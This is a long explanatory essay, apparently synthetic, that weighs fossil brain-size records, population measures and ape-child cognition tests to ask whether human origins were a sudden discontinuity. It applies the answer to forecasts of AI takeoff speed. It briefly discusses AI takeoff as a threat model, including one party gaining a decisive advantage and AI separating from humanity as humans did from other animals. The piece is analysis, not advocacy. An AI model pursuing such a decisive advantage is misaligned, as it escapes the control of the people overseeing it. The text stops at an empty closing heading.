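# Was the origin of humans a discontinuity? Brain size, cognition, population and ecological impact as measures, and what each implies for AI takeoff

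## The argument from human origins, and what counts as a discontinuity

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived in Africa roughly seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. There are now more than eight billion humans, who farm a large part of the planet's land and have walked on the Moon, but only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, who live in the forests and woodlands of equatorial Africa. People who forecast artificial intelligence often argue that because a modest biological change produced a species that dominates the planet, a modest improvement in AI might also have enormous effects, and might have them suddenly. This argument assumes that the origin of humans was itself sudden, but whether it was depends on what one measures.

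*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on how AI may develop, gives the general form of the argument under the heading "hominid variation". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with roughly the range of abilities a person has. Humans are vastly more successful, in certain ways, than other hominins (the members of the human lineage since its split from the chimpanzee lineage), although little evolutionary time separates them. So it seems that evolution reached a point, somewhere on the approach to human-level intelligence, at which its returns rose discontinuously, and AI research may reach such a point too. AI Impacts places the discontinuity "in returns, if not in intelligence itself", which allows that intelligence could have increased gradually throughout while its payoff rose abruptly.

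Looser versions of the argument drop the hedge. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, relies only on the observation that humans became much more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years of the split. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees, whose descendants soon had language, art and science and came to dominate the world. But language is an ability, science is a body of knowledge that nobody had for most of human existence, and domination is a relation to every other species, and they arose at very different times. An argument that treats them as one change can combine the size of one with the speed of another.

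AI Impacts itself finds the argument weak. Evolution was selecting for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, rather than for most of what humans now excel at, and it is unclear that humans outdid earlier hominins in that ability by an unusual margin. If so, a designer who aimed at human-like success from the start could probably get some way towards it with a chimpanzee-sized brain. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has developed this idea into a longer argument against a sudden leap. AI Impacts also doubts that human success is due to individual minds at all, since groups of humans share what they learn through language.

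The comparison also has a simpler problem. Chimpanzees are cousins of humans, with seven million years of separate evolution behind them, and every other species on the human branch is extinct. The difference between living humans and chimpanzees therefore doesn't show whether the human line's share of the change happened suddenly or gradually. Finding that out requires a series of measurements over time, which means deciding what to measure.

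### Four measures of success and intelligence

"Intelligent" and "successful" mean different things, and each covers at least two quantities. Intelligence can refer to brain size or to cognitive ability, which is what an animal can work out, learn or remember. Researchers estimate brain size in fossils from endocranial volume, the volume of the inside of the skull. They can test cognitive ability directly only in living species, so for extinct hominins they have to infer it from tools and other remains. Success can refer to population, the number of individuals alive at a time, or to ecological impact, which includes the animals a species drives extinct, the land it takes over and its share of the total mass of living things.

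These measures need not move together. Ants far outnumber people but are not clever. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the human case is a sample of one, and points out that cleverness does not reliably bring power over other animals. For example, leopards sometimes eat the chimpanzees that share their forests.

AI Impacts considers a separate argument from brain size. If size is the main difference between humans and their relatives, then a fairly small increase had a large effect, and AI developers might likewise get outsized gains by adding hardware. The objection is that developers would notice this early and would already be running very large systems by the time AGI was close, which leaves little room for a late jump. AI Impacts says that evidence on three questions might change its mind: whether individual humans are radically superior to apes on particular measures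 of ability, how much of human success comes from individual ability rather than from sharing innovations, and how brain size relates quantitatively to specific skills.

### How to size a discontinuity

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as progress far above what the past trend predicts, and sizes it by the years of past progress that arrive at once. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the arithmetic:

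size = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If past growth was exponential, the extrapolation follows the exponential curve. Either way, establishing a trend requires at least two earlier points. Subtracting the elapsed years avoids counting expected growth as a discontinuity, which is an easy mistake when records are patchy. For example, if a measure stands still for a century and then rises by exactly a century's worth of growth at the old rate, the discontinuity is zero.

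AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) classes a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress as moderate and a bigger one as large, and calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-formed trend. These size thresholds suit inventions but make no sense for fossils, whose dates can be wrong by tens of thousands of years. The same calculation can be applied to human evolution, but with different thresholds.

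Whether something counts as a discontinuity can depend on the measure, even when the facts are not in dispute. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a discontinuity of about 7,000 years. Measured by destruction per unit of cost, they show no clear jump, though AI Impacts considers its evidence on cost weak. Similarly, the transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was an enormous leap for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

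The size of a discontinuity also depends on the assumed shape of the past trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line. So for any measure that was already accelerating, much of an apparent jump may come from fitting too gentle a curve to the earlier data.

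AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found a large, robust discontinuity in 12 of them. It chose trends that looked likely to contain one, so the share among all technological trends is probably lower. Grace came to think discontinuities were more common than she had supposed, though still not very common.

### Measures that start from zero

The calculation fails when a measure starts at zero, because the past rate of progress is then zero and any progress counts as infinitely many years' worth. AI Impacts gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in the world went from zero to one, which was more progress than in all of previous history. This happens once for every measure that starts at zero, so AI Impacts handles such cases separately and leaves them out of its counts.

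Humans have many firsts of this kind, including the first written sentence and the first spacecraft. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) treats the gap between humans and chimpanzees in understanding and technology as a step from zero to one, and concludes that nothing can repeat it. Chimpanzees can hardly understand human science or politics, whereas humans can already use physics, game theory and evolutionary theory to say a fair amount about minds far more powerful than their own. If Vinding is right, the most striking part of human origins has no counterpart in the step from humans to AI. His argument leaves open how large the human change was on measures that did not start at zero.

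One objection is that a new thing could "start high", with large effects as soon as it arrives. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely for anything important. If a new trait mattered, some broader and older measure should jump along with it. An AI with a revolutionary ability, for instance, should also suddenly get better at turning resources into profit. Applied to human origins, this suggests looking beyond the first sentence or the first spear to quantities that were already positive for apes, such as the food a group could get or the number of individuals it could keep alive. The reply assumes that the broad measure rises soon after the trait appears. But an ability could exist for a hundred thousand years before it became useful, and the jump in the broad measure would then give too late a date for its origin.

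Brain size, population and ecological impact are all positive for every ape, so they pass this filter. Whether cognitive ability passes depends on the test. If chimpanzees score zero, the human advantage is infinite by construction, so it is finite only on tests that chimpanzees can partly pass.

### Jumps, breaks and speed

People use "abrupt" for three different patterns, and a small invented example separates them. A measure starts at 100 and stands at 250 six centuries later. It could have got there by any of these routes:

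| Century | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 230 | 240 | 250 |
| Break in growth rate | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 170 | 210 | 250 |
| Steady fast growth | 100 | 125 | 150 | 175 | 200 | 225 | 250 |

In the example with a jump in level, the measure normally grows by 10 a century but gains 100 between centuries 3 and 4, then returns to its old pace. That one century contains ten centuries of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 900 years. In the example with a break in growth rate, the pace rises permanently from 10 a century to 40, without any jump in level. In the example with steady fast growth, the rate never changes, so the discontinuity is zero at every point, even though the total gain may look dramatic to someone used to slower growth.

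Someone who knew only the values 100 and 250 could not tell these histories apart, and anyone who reasons only from living chimpanzees and living humans is in the same position. Sparse data can also exaggerate a break in growth rate. With one reading per century, the break registers as a discontinuity of 300 years, because 40 units, which would have taken four centuries at the old rate, arrive in one. With a reading every year, it registers as about three years, too small for AI Impacts to count. The fossil record has very few readings, so a lasting change of pace can easily be mistaken for a sudden jump.

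In technology, sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to coincide with discontinuities. Grace saw fairly sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when one new material put it 140 years ahead of trend. It then rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

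### What "takeoff" means

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having transformative ones. Writers classify it by speed and by continuity, which are easy to confuse. "Fast" and "slow" usually refer to how long takeoff lasts. According to Daniel Kokotajlo's study for AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. "Continuous" and "discontinuous" refer to how takeoff compares with the past trend. A takeoff is discontinuous if it far exceeds what extrapolating that trend would have predicted, and continuous otherwise.

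Christiano's well-known definition combines the two. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. That is still very fast growth by ordinary standards, and *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* says the word has led people to argue past each other. A smooth takeoff might even finish sooner than an abrupt one, since AI would be speeding up AI research throughout. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares smooth progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is dangerously steep. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, without a jump.

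*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes smooth growth that would reach infinity at a finite date (a vertical asymptote) from smooth growth that is faster than exponential but never does so. It finds the asymptote harder to reach than recent economic models had implied.

Sources disagree about how much it matters whether an AI takeoff is discontinuous. AI Impacts holds that a large discontinuity is arguably required for a single party to gain a decisive advantage, or for a single deployment to be all-important. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a possible AI takeoff to humanity's separation from other animals, but maintains that the takeoff's speed would affect only how soon people must act, not the outcome.

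### The dates

The main events of the human story are these. The older dates are approximate, and new finds keep moving them.

| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee lineage | 7 million years ago |
| First known stone tools | 3.3 million years ago (2.6 million on a stricter reading) |
| Earliest known fossils of the genus *Homo* | 2.8 million years ago |
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago |
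| Farming | 11,000 years ago |
| Industry | 250 years ago |

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 4% of the time since the split, and has farmed for less than 4% of its own existence. The species was already some 290,000 years old when farming began, so a measure that rose sharply with farming is poor evidence that a slightly better brain brings sudden gains.

World output seems to be such a measure. Kokotajlo generalised Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff to any length of time, then searched historical estimates for faster takeoffs, in which output doubled within some number of years without having previously doubled within four times that number. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without any earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though the estimates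 for that period are sparse. Farming began around 9000 BC, during the earlier interval.

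## What fossil skulls show about brain size

Brain size is the only one of the measures with a record that goes back almost to the split from the chimpanzee lineage. Researchers traditionally measured endocranial volume by making a cast of the inside of the braincase, called an endocast, and finding how much water it displaced. They now more often scan the skull and compute the volume from the images. Either way, they usually have to reconstruct missing parts first. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall 2023) gives the example of a skullcap from Ngawi in Java, which measured 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml, about 10% more, by scanning. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall thinks the condition of a specimen usually matters more than the method.

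The cavity inside the skull is also bigger than the brain, because it contains fluid-filled spaces. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, puts the excess at 5–10% and says it is larger in large-brained species. Endocranial volumes therefore slightly exaggerate how much brains grew.

A skull's brain volume is of little use without a date and a species, and both are uncertain. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) gives the standard error of a hominin date as generally 5–8% of the age, which is about 100,000 years for a fossil from the middle of the record. Experts also disagree about which species many skulls belong to. Comparing brain with body requires a body mass too, which researchers estimate from other bones, preferably those of the leg and hip. Most skulls are found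 without them. A species average is a poor substitute because, as Dunbar points out, body size can differ by up to 50% between populations of one living species.

Tattersall's compilation gives these averages. Chimpanzees are there for comparison.

| Species | Approximate age of the fossils | Mean volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | living | 405 ml | – |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years | 446 ml | 4 |
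| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million years | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6 million years | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 years | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 175,000–40,000 years | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | last ice age | 1,499 ml | 29 |

The oldest proposed hominin skull, *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* from Chad, is about seven million years old and held 360–370 ml, less than a chimpanzee's. Brain volume roughly quadrupled between then and the last ice age, but *Homo sapiens* was not far ahead of its closest relatives. Neanderthals averaged 94% of the *Homo sapiens* volume, though a group of ten mostly late Neanderthals averaged 1,567 ml, more than the *Homo sapiens* figure. *Homo heidelbergensis*, which may be the ancestor of both, had already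 reached 82% of the *Homo sapiens* volume.

So hominin brains did not go from ape-sized to modern in a single step. The table can't show much more than that, because some of its averages come from only four or six skulls, and a species average hides any change that happened while the species existed.

### Growth within species and between them

The same table of averages could come from two patterns. Brains could have grown gradually within each species, or new species could have arrived with larger brains that then stayed the same size until the next species appeared. Biologists call the second pattern punctuated equilibrium.

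Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tried to separate them. They used 285 skulls, dating from about seven million years ago to the end of the last ice age. They built 1,000 versions of the dataset, each time drawing every skull's age at random from its possible range, and its species too where experts disagree. They also sampled 1,000 possible hominin family trees, because the relationships between the species are uncertain. They ran each of 24 statistical models 1,000 times and accepted an effect only if it was statistically significant in at least 95% of the runs.

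The team split each skull's date into two numbers, the average date of its species and how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived. For example, a skull from 400,000 years ago, in a species with an average date of 500,000 years ago, has an offset of 100,000 years later. Brain volume that rises with later offsets shows that brains grew while a species lasted, and volume that rises with later species dates shows that later species had larger brains. The team split body mass in the same way to separate increases in brain size from increases in body size.

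Within species, brain volume increased over time. Once the models accounted for body mass and relatedness, neither a species' average date nor the number of times its lineage had split predicted its brain volume. Species with larger bodies did have larger brains. Püschel and colleagues conclude that brains grew gradually within each species, and that increases in body size when new species formed allowed the gains to persist. They also found that brains grew faster in later species, with a correlation of 0.74 between a species' date and its rate of brain growth, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest.

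The weakest part of the analysis is body mass, which was missing for 184 of the 285 skulls. The team filled each gap with a random value from the range for that species or, for species with many skulls, from the range for that species in the same period and region. Random values weaken any real link in the data between brain and body size within a species, so some of the apparent brain growth might be due to growth in bodies. However, the link is also weak within living primate species, including humans, and the team got the same result when it filled the gaps by another method.

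The result also depends on where one species ends and the next begins. Tattersall reaches the opposite conclusion, that most increases came with new species. Skulls from Java can support either view. They average 917 ml at Sangiran, where they are over a million years old, 986 ml at Sambungmacan, where they are perhaps 500,000 years old, and 1,148 ml at Ngandong, where they are about 110,000 years old. If all of these people were *Homo erectus*, brains grew within a species. If the Ngandong people were a separate species, as Tattersall suspects, most of the increase is a difference between species. Püschel and colleagues tried several other classifications and their result held, but Tattersall believes that researchers still recognise too few species. Classification matters less than it seems to for whether there was a leap, because the volumes in Java rose over about a million years however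 the skulls are classified.

### Why the measured rate depends on the interval

Gingerich avoided the species problem by merging 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls, without dividing them by species. The series covers 3.19 million years and leaves out the robust australopiths, a side branch with massive teeth. He then fitted a straight line to the natural logarithm of volume, since growth by a constant percentage makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The slope was 0.416 log units per million years, which is growth of about 52% per million years, or a doubling every 1.7 million years.

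The estimated rate of change is much higher over short intervals. Gingerich expresses rates in standard deviations per generation, where one standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ, is about 10% of brain volume. The fitted line rises by about 0.0001 standard deviations per 25-year generation. When he instead compared every pair of dates in the series and extrapolated down to a single generation, he got 0.15, which is more than a thousand times as fast and close to the typical rate that biologists measure in living populations.

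Both figures can be right, because changes in opposite directions cancel out over time. Suppose the average volume changes by 0.1 ml every generation. If every change is an increase, 10,000 generations add 1,000 ml, and the measured rate is the same over any interval. If each change is equally likely to be up or down, the typical net change is only about 10 ml, because it grows with the square root of the number of generations. The rate measured over the whole period is then a hundredth of the rate over one generation. If volume always returns to the same average, the net change stays near 0.1 ml however long the period, so the measured rate falls towards zero. So anyone who compares a fast recent rate with a slow ancient one, without matching the intervals, will see an acceleration even where there was none.

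Gingerich turns this into a test. If the net change is proportional to the interval raised to a power *s*, then *s* is 1 for steady growth, 0.5 for random change and 0 for stasis (fluctuation around a fixed average). The full series gives 0.29, between stasis and random change. But skulls of nearly the same age also differ because individuals differ and because the dates are wrong, and this noise inflates the short-interval differences and pushes *s* down. So he grouped the skulls into 100,000-year bins, to match the precision of the dates, and smoothed the result slightly. Four phases then appeared:

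| Years ago | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 3.2–2.0 million | stasis |
| 2.0–1.5 million | growth |
| 1.5–0.7 million | stasis |
| 0.7 million–10,000 | growth |

Neighbouring phases overlap by several hundred thousand years. How the phases are classified also depends on the size of the time bins. With 50,000-year bins, Gingerich can't distinguish the two growth phases from random change. With 200,000-year bins, he can distinguish the growth phases but not the periods of stasis. The turning points near 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago appear with most bin sizes, and he found no simple explanation for them in the records of climate, other animals or hominin behaviour.

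At these turning points the growth rate of brain size changed, but brain size itself did not jump. The last came about 400,000 years before the earliest known *Homo sapiens*. The flat phases do not necessarily contradict Püschel and colleagues. Gingerich's series pools several species, so the average can hide growth within one species when smaller-brained relatives fall into the same bin.

### Irregular growth and its causes

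Tattersall examines the record region by region and finds it "extremely episodic and irregular". In East Africa he sees no consistent growth between about two million and 900,000 years ago. A skull from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, 1.2–1.4 million years old, held 1,067 ml, but a later one from Olorgesailie in Kenya, about 900,000 years old, held only 700–800 ml. By around 600,000 years ago, *Homo heidelbergensis* had appeared, with a much larger brain. In Java, by contrast, brain volume kept rising between about a million and 100,000 years ago. In Europe, Neanderthal brains became about 15% larger than those of their presumed ancestors within a few hundred thousand years. Tattersall infers that brains grew independently on three continents. He also notes that the australopiths who made the first stone tools did not develop larger brains as a result.

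The appearance of *Homo heidelbergensis* in Africa is the best candidate for a jump in level, and AI Impacts' formula gives a rough estimate of its size. Two African skulls from about a million years ago each had a brain volume of 995 ml. Growth from 995 ml to 1,227 ml would take about 500,000 years at Gingerich's long-term rate. It took about 400,000, so the discontinuity is around 100,000 years, which is no more than the typical error in the dates. Starting from the small Olorgesailie skull instead gives a discontinuity of almost 900,000 years. Because the result depends so much on the choice of one skull, the record can neither establish a jump nor rule one out.

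The usual assumption is that brains grew because bigger ones made individuals more successful, so natural selection kept favouring them generation after generation. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, tested this with 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones. They recorded the positions of landmarks on the outside of each skull and arranged the skulls into a sequence of populations, with six steps leading to living people and five to the late Neanderthals. They compared six models of change, including a steady push in one direction, a random walk and stasis.

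The braincase changed shape mainly by becoming higher and broader. A random-walk model received 96% of the statistical support for this change on the line to *Homo sapiens* and 93% on the line to the Neanderthals. For overall size, versions of stasis received 84% and 88%, respectively. A steady push in one direction had little support for either shape or size.

Stasis scored best for size, which is odd because Hubbe and Harvati's own measurements show the braincase enlarging from early *Homo* to *Homo heidelbergensis*. This is partly because the scoring penalises models with more parameters. A steady push needs an extra parameter for its direction, and with only five or six points, a modest improvement in fit can't make up for the penalty. Without the penalty, the steady push would have looked better on the main shape trends. The results for the Neanderthal line were also fragile, since more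 complex models scored best when the earliest population was dropped. Every model also assumes that one process operated throughout, so a record that alternates between growth and stasis, like Gingerich's, would count against a steady push even if selection caused all the growth. The study is therefore evidence against a constant pressure for larger brains, but not evidence that brains failed to grow, since a random walk can end up far from where it started.

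Brains might also have grown without direct selection for size. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) discuss a mathematical model that reproduces many features of brain and body growth in six hominin species. Selection in the model acts only on fertility, and large brains evolve as a by-product. They have not yet compared the model statistically with rival models. If the model is right, evolution was not selecting for intelligence during most of this period, which would strengthen AI Impacts' objection that evolution was selecting for something else.

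"Gradual", "stepped" and "accelerating" describe different properties of the record, and all three could be true. Brains could have grown by small amounts each generation, paused for long periods, and grown faster in later species. Püschel and colleagues have good evidence that brains grew within species as researchers now define them. Gingerich's phases are evidence that the pace varied, at least at one timescale. None of these analyses finds a single leap at the origin of *Homo sapiens*.

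### Brain size relative to body size

Large animals tend to have large brains, so part of the increase could reflect larger bodies. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) uses data from other primates to predict a hominin's brain size from its body mass, allowing for similarities between related species. It predicts 438 ml for a primate of human body mass. Its figure for humans, from 66 fossil skulls, is 1,478 ml, or 238% more.

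The excess was already 59% in *Australopithecus afarensis*, and it was 98% in *Homo habilis*, 121% in *Homo erectus* and 201% in Neanderthals. The estimated female body weight is 57 kg for both *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, so on these estimates body size explains none of the difference between those two species. However, the *Homo erectus* estimate comes from only four individuals.

An earlier, much-discussed analysis put the human brain at only 10% above its expected size. Miller and colleagues object that it ignored how closely species are related and included humans in the data used to predict the human value, which pulls the prediction towards the actual value. Estimates also vary with the reference group and method. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, for instance, put the human brain at more than five times the expected size and australopith brains at about twice.

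Miller and colleagues also found that an accelerating trend fitted the growth of the excess clearly better than a steady one. This agrees with Püschel and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence than the agreement might suggest, because the test used only nine hominin species and the two studies share many of the same fossils.

Brain volume may also miss a change in what the brain contained. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, based on dissolving brain tissue and counting the nuclei that remain. Species with larger brains tend to have more neurons, so the number probably rose as hominin brains grew. But fossils preserve no neurons, so counts for extinct hominins are calculated from volume and can't show a leap that the volumes lack.

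Comparisons among living primates reveal more about the brain's proportions than fossil skulls do. The human neocortex, the outer layer involved in perception, planning and language, is very large relative to the body, but Miller and colleagues found that it is no larger than expected relative to the rest of the brain. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, did expand relative to the rest of the brain, but this happened in the common ancestor of all apes. In these broad proportions, the human brain looks like an enlarged ape brain, though such a comparison would not detect finer differences in wiring.

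### Small brains among recent hominins

Not every hominin lineage grew larger brains. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, around the time of the earliest known *Homo sapiens*, and two of its skulls had brain volumes of 465 and 560 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, lived about 100,000 years ago and had a brain of 426 ml, only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Both species had small bodies. Tattersall thinks their lineages probably never had larger brains, and he would not put either species in the genus *Homo*.

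Gingerich left both species out of his analysis because he was studying the broad lineage that led to living people. That is reasonable, but it means his trend describes a lineage chosen because its living descendants, who have large brains, were the ones he wanted to explain. Some hominins alive 300,000 years ago had brains three times the size of others, so someone observing them all could not have assumed that brains generally grew. Püschel and colleagues included the two species and checked whether they followed a different pattern from the rest. Their main results did not change substantially.

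*Homo sapiens* brains may have shrunk recently. Tattersall gives an average of 1,330 ml for living people, about 11% below his ice-age figure. He attributes the decline to symbolic thought, which he believes gave better results and needed less brain tissue.

In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) used 987 fossil and museum specimens to date the decline to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on the group's knowledge and so needed less brain tissue, and drew a parallel with ants. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the data in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* and disagreed. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, where Villmoare works, only 23 skulls came from the relevant period, from places as far apart as England,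 China, Mali and Algeria, while more than half of the 987 represented just the past 100 years. In Liverpool John Moores University's *Study dismisses hypothesized reduction in modern human brain size*, Villmoare and Grabowski also say they found no reduction over any period since our species began.

DeSilva's group has since defended its finding, but 23 skulls from three continents are too few to date a worldwide change to within a few centuries. There may separately have been a slower decline since the ice age, but Tattersall's comparison rests on 29 ice-age skulls, which may not be typical of the people alive at the time.

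### What volume says about ability

Brain volume clearly has some connection with ability. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, among primate species, absolute volume predicts performance on cognitive tests better than measures adjusted for body mass do. This is a reason to take the original series in millilitres seriously, even though researchers often prefer relative size. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles argue that larger hominin brains probably brought large gains in ability, because artificial neural networks perform better when developers make them larger. But it would be circular to use that argument here and then treat human evolution as evidence about what larger AI systems will do.

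Human brains reached their present size long before farming, writing and industry, so growth in volume can't have been the immediate cause of any of them. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, had brain volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 ml, both above the average for living people. Many researchers count the skulls as the earliest known *Homo sapiens*, though Tattersall does not.

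Among living people, the correlation between brain volume and intelligence test scores is roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so differences in volume account for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Volume could still have mattered more over the whole of human evolution, because living people's brains differ relatively little in size. One standard deviation is about 125 ml, whereas the average human brain is more than 900 ml larger than the average chimpanzee brain. We can't infer from such a narrow range how much ability the first few hundred extra millilitres brought, or whether it came gradually.

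## What experiments with apes and children show about ability

Psychologists can't test extinct species such as *Homo erectus*, so there is no series of ability scores through time to compare with the series of skulls. They have only present-day scores, from humans and from living relatives such as chimpanzees. Testing a more distant relative, such as orangutans, helps a little. A skill that all three species share was probably present in their common ancestor, while one found only in humans probably arose on the human line. At best, these comparisons give a starting point about seven million years ago and an end point today.

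A commentary called *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) blames the extinction of closely related hominins for the apparent discontinuity between human and animal minds. (An autapomorphy is a trait that only one lineage has.)

Even the present difference in ability is hard to measure. An 800 ml skull holds twice as much as a 400 ml one, but a test score of 80% doesn't necessarily mean twice the ability of a score of 40%. A score of zero means only that the test was too hard, and nobody knows whether going from 40% to 50% takes as much extra ability as going from 80% to 90%.

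### The same tasks for children and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compares two explanations of human ability. The general intelligence hypothesis is that larger brains made people better at everything, including memory, learning and planning. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that people evolved a particular set of social skills for communicating, learning from others and working out what others intend. On this view, these skills appear early in childhood, and children use them to learn what their group already knows. Most of what adults can do and apes can't, such as mathematics, would come from that learning, and a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

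If people simply have more general intelligence, children too young for school should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If the cultural hypothesis is right, the children should be well ahead on social tasks and about level on physical ones.

The team tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 at African sanctuaries, and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 at an Indonesian care centre. Each completed 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward as it changed places, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included following a person's gaze and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. The table gives the share of correct responses.

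| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Chimpanzees did as well as the children on physical tasks but scored about half as well on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues consider this strong support for the cultural hypothesis. They suggest that two-year-olds still understand the physical world about as well as the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees did.

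The averages combine tasks with very different results. The tie on causality covers four tasks. Chimpanzees did far better at using a stick, with 74% against the children's 23%, but that task was a single trial, and the children did better on the other three, which required a judgement before acting. Without the stick task, the children average 80% on causality and the chimpanzees 63%. Much of the children's social lead came from one task, social learning, which had only three trials. Without it, the lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large. The children were therefore ahead on some physical reasoning too, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case.

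### Objections to the comparison

The children were toddlers, whereas the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The team chose toddlers to test children before school had much influence on them, but the children had already been talking for about a year, so culture had already had some influence. The size of the gap also depends on the children's age. Human adults would beat chimpanzees on most of the physical tasks, so the tie holds only for young children. The cultural hypothesis attributes the later gains to learning from others, but children's brains are also still maturing, and nobody could ethically raise children without a culture to find out how much each contributes.

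The testers were human, which might have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes do better with a member of their own species. The children were also shyer than the apes with new people and objects, and shyness had no relation to social scores in any of the three species. However, they also note that domestic dogs beat chimpanzees on social tasks and do worse on physical ones. They see this as relevant because people have bred dogs to live with humans, but it could equally mean that the social tasks partly measure how closely a species attends to humans.

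Captivity could bias the results in either direction. These apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, so they may have been better than wild apes at reading people, but they may also have missed whatever young apes learn in the forest.

Results from other species raise doubts about the tasks. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have since given some or all of them to ten more primate species and four kinds of parrot. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes, despite their much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. It is more likely that the tasks are too coarse to tell these species apart than that monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees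 are equally intelligent. If so, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weak evidence that their general abilities are equal.

Orangutans provide some independent support for the cultural hypothesis. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two species living in similar zoo conditions. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. But this supports a broader version of the hypothesis, in which selection for learning from others also improves an animal's ability to solve problems alone. This version fits the children's lead on causal reasoning, but it's harder to distinguish from the general intelligence hypothesis because it also predicts gains outside the social domain.

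### How the choice of scale changes the gap

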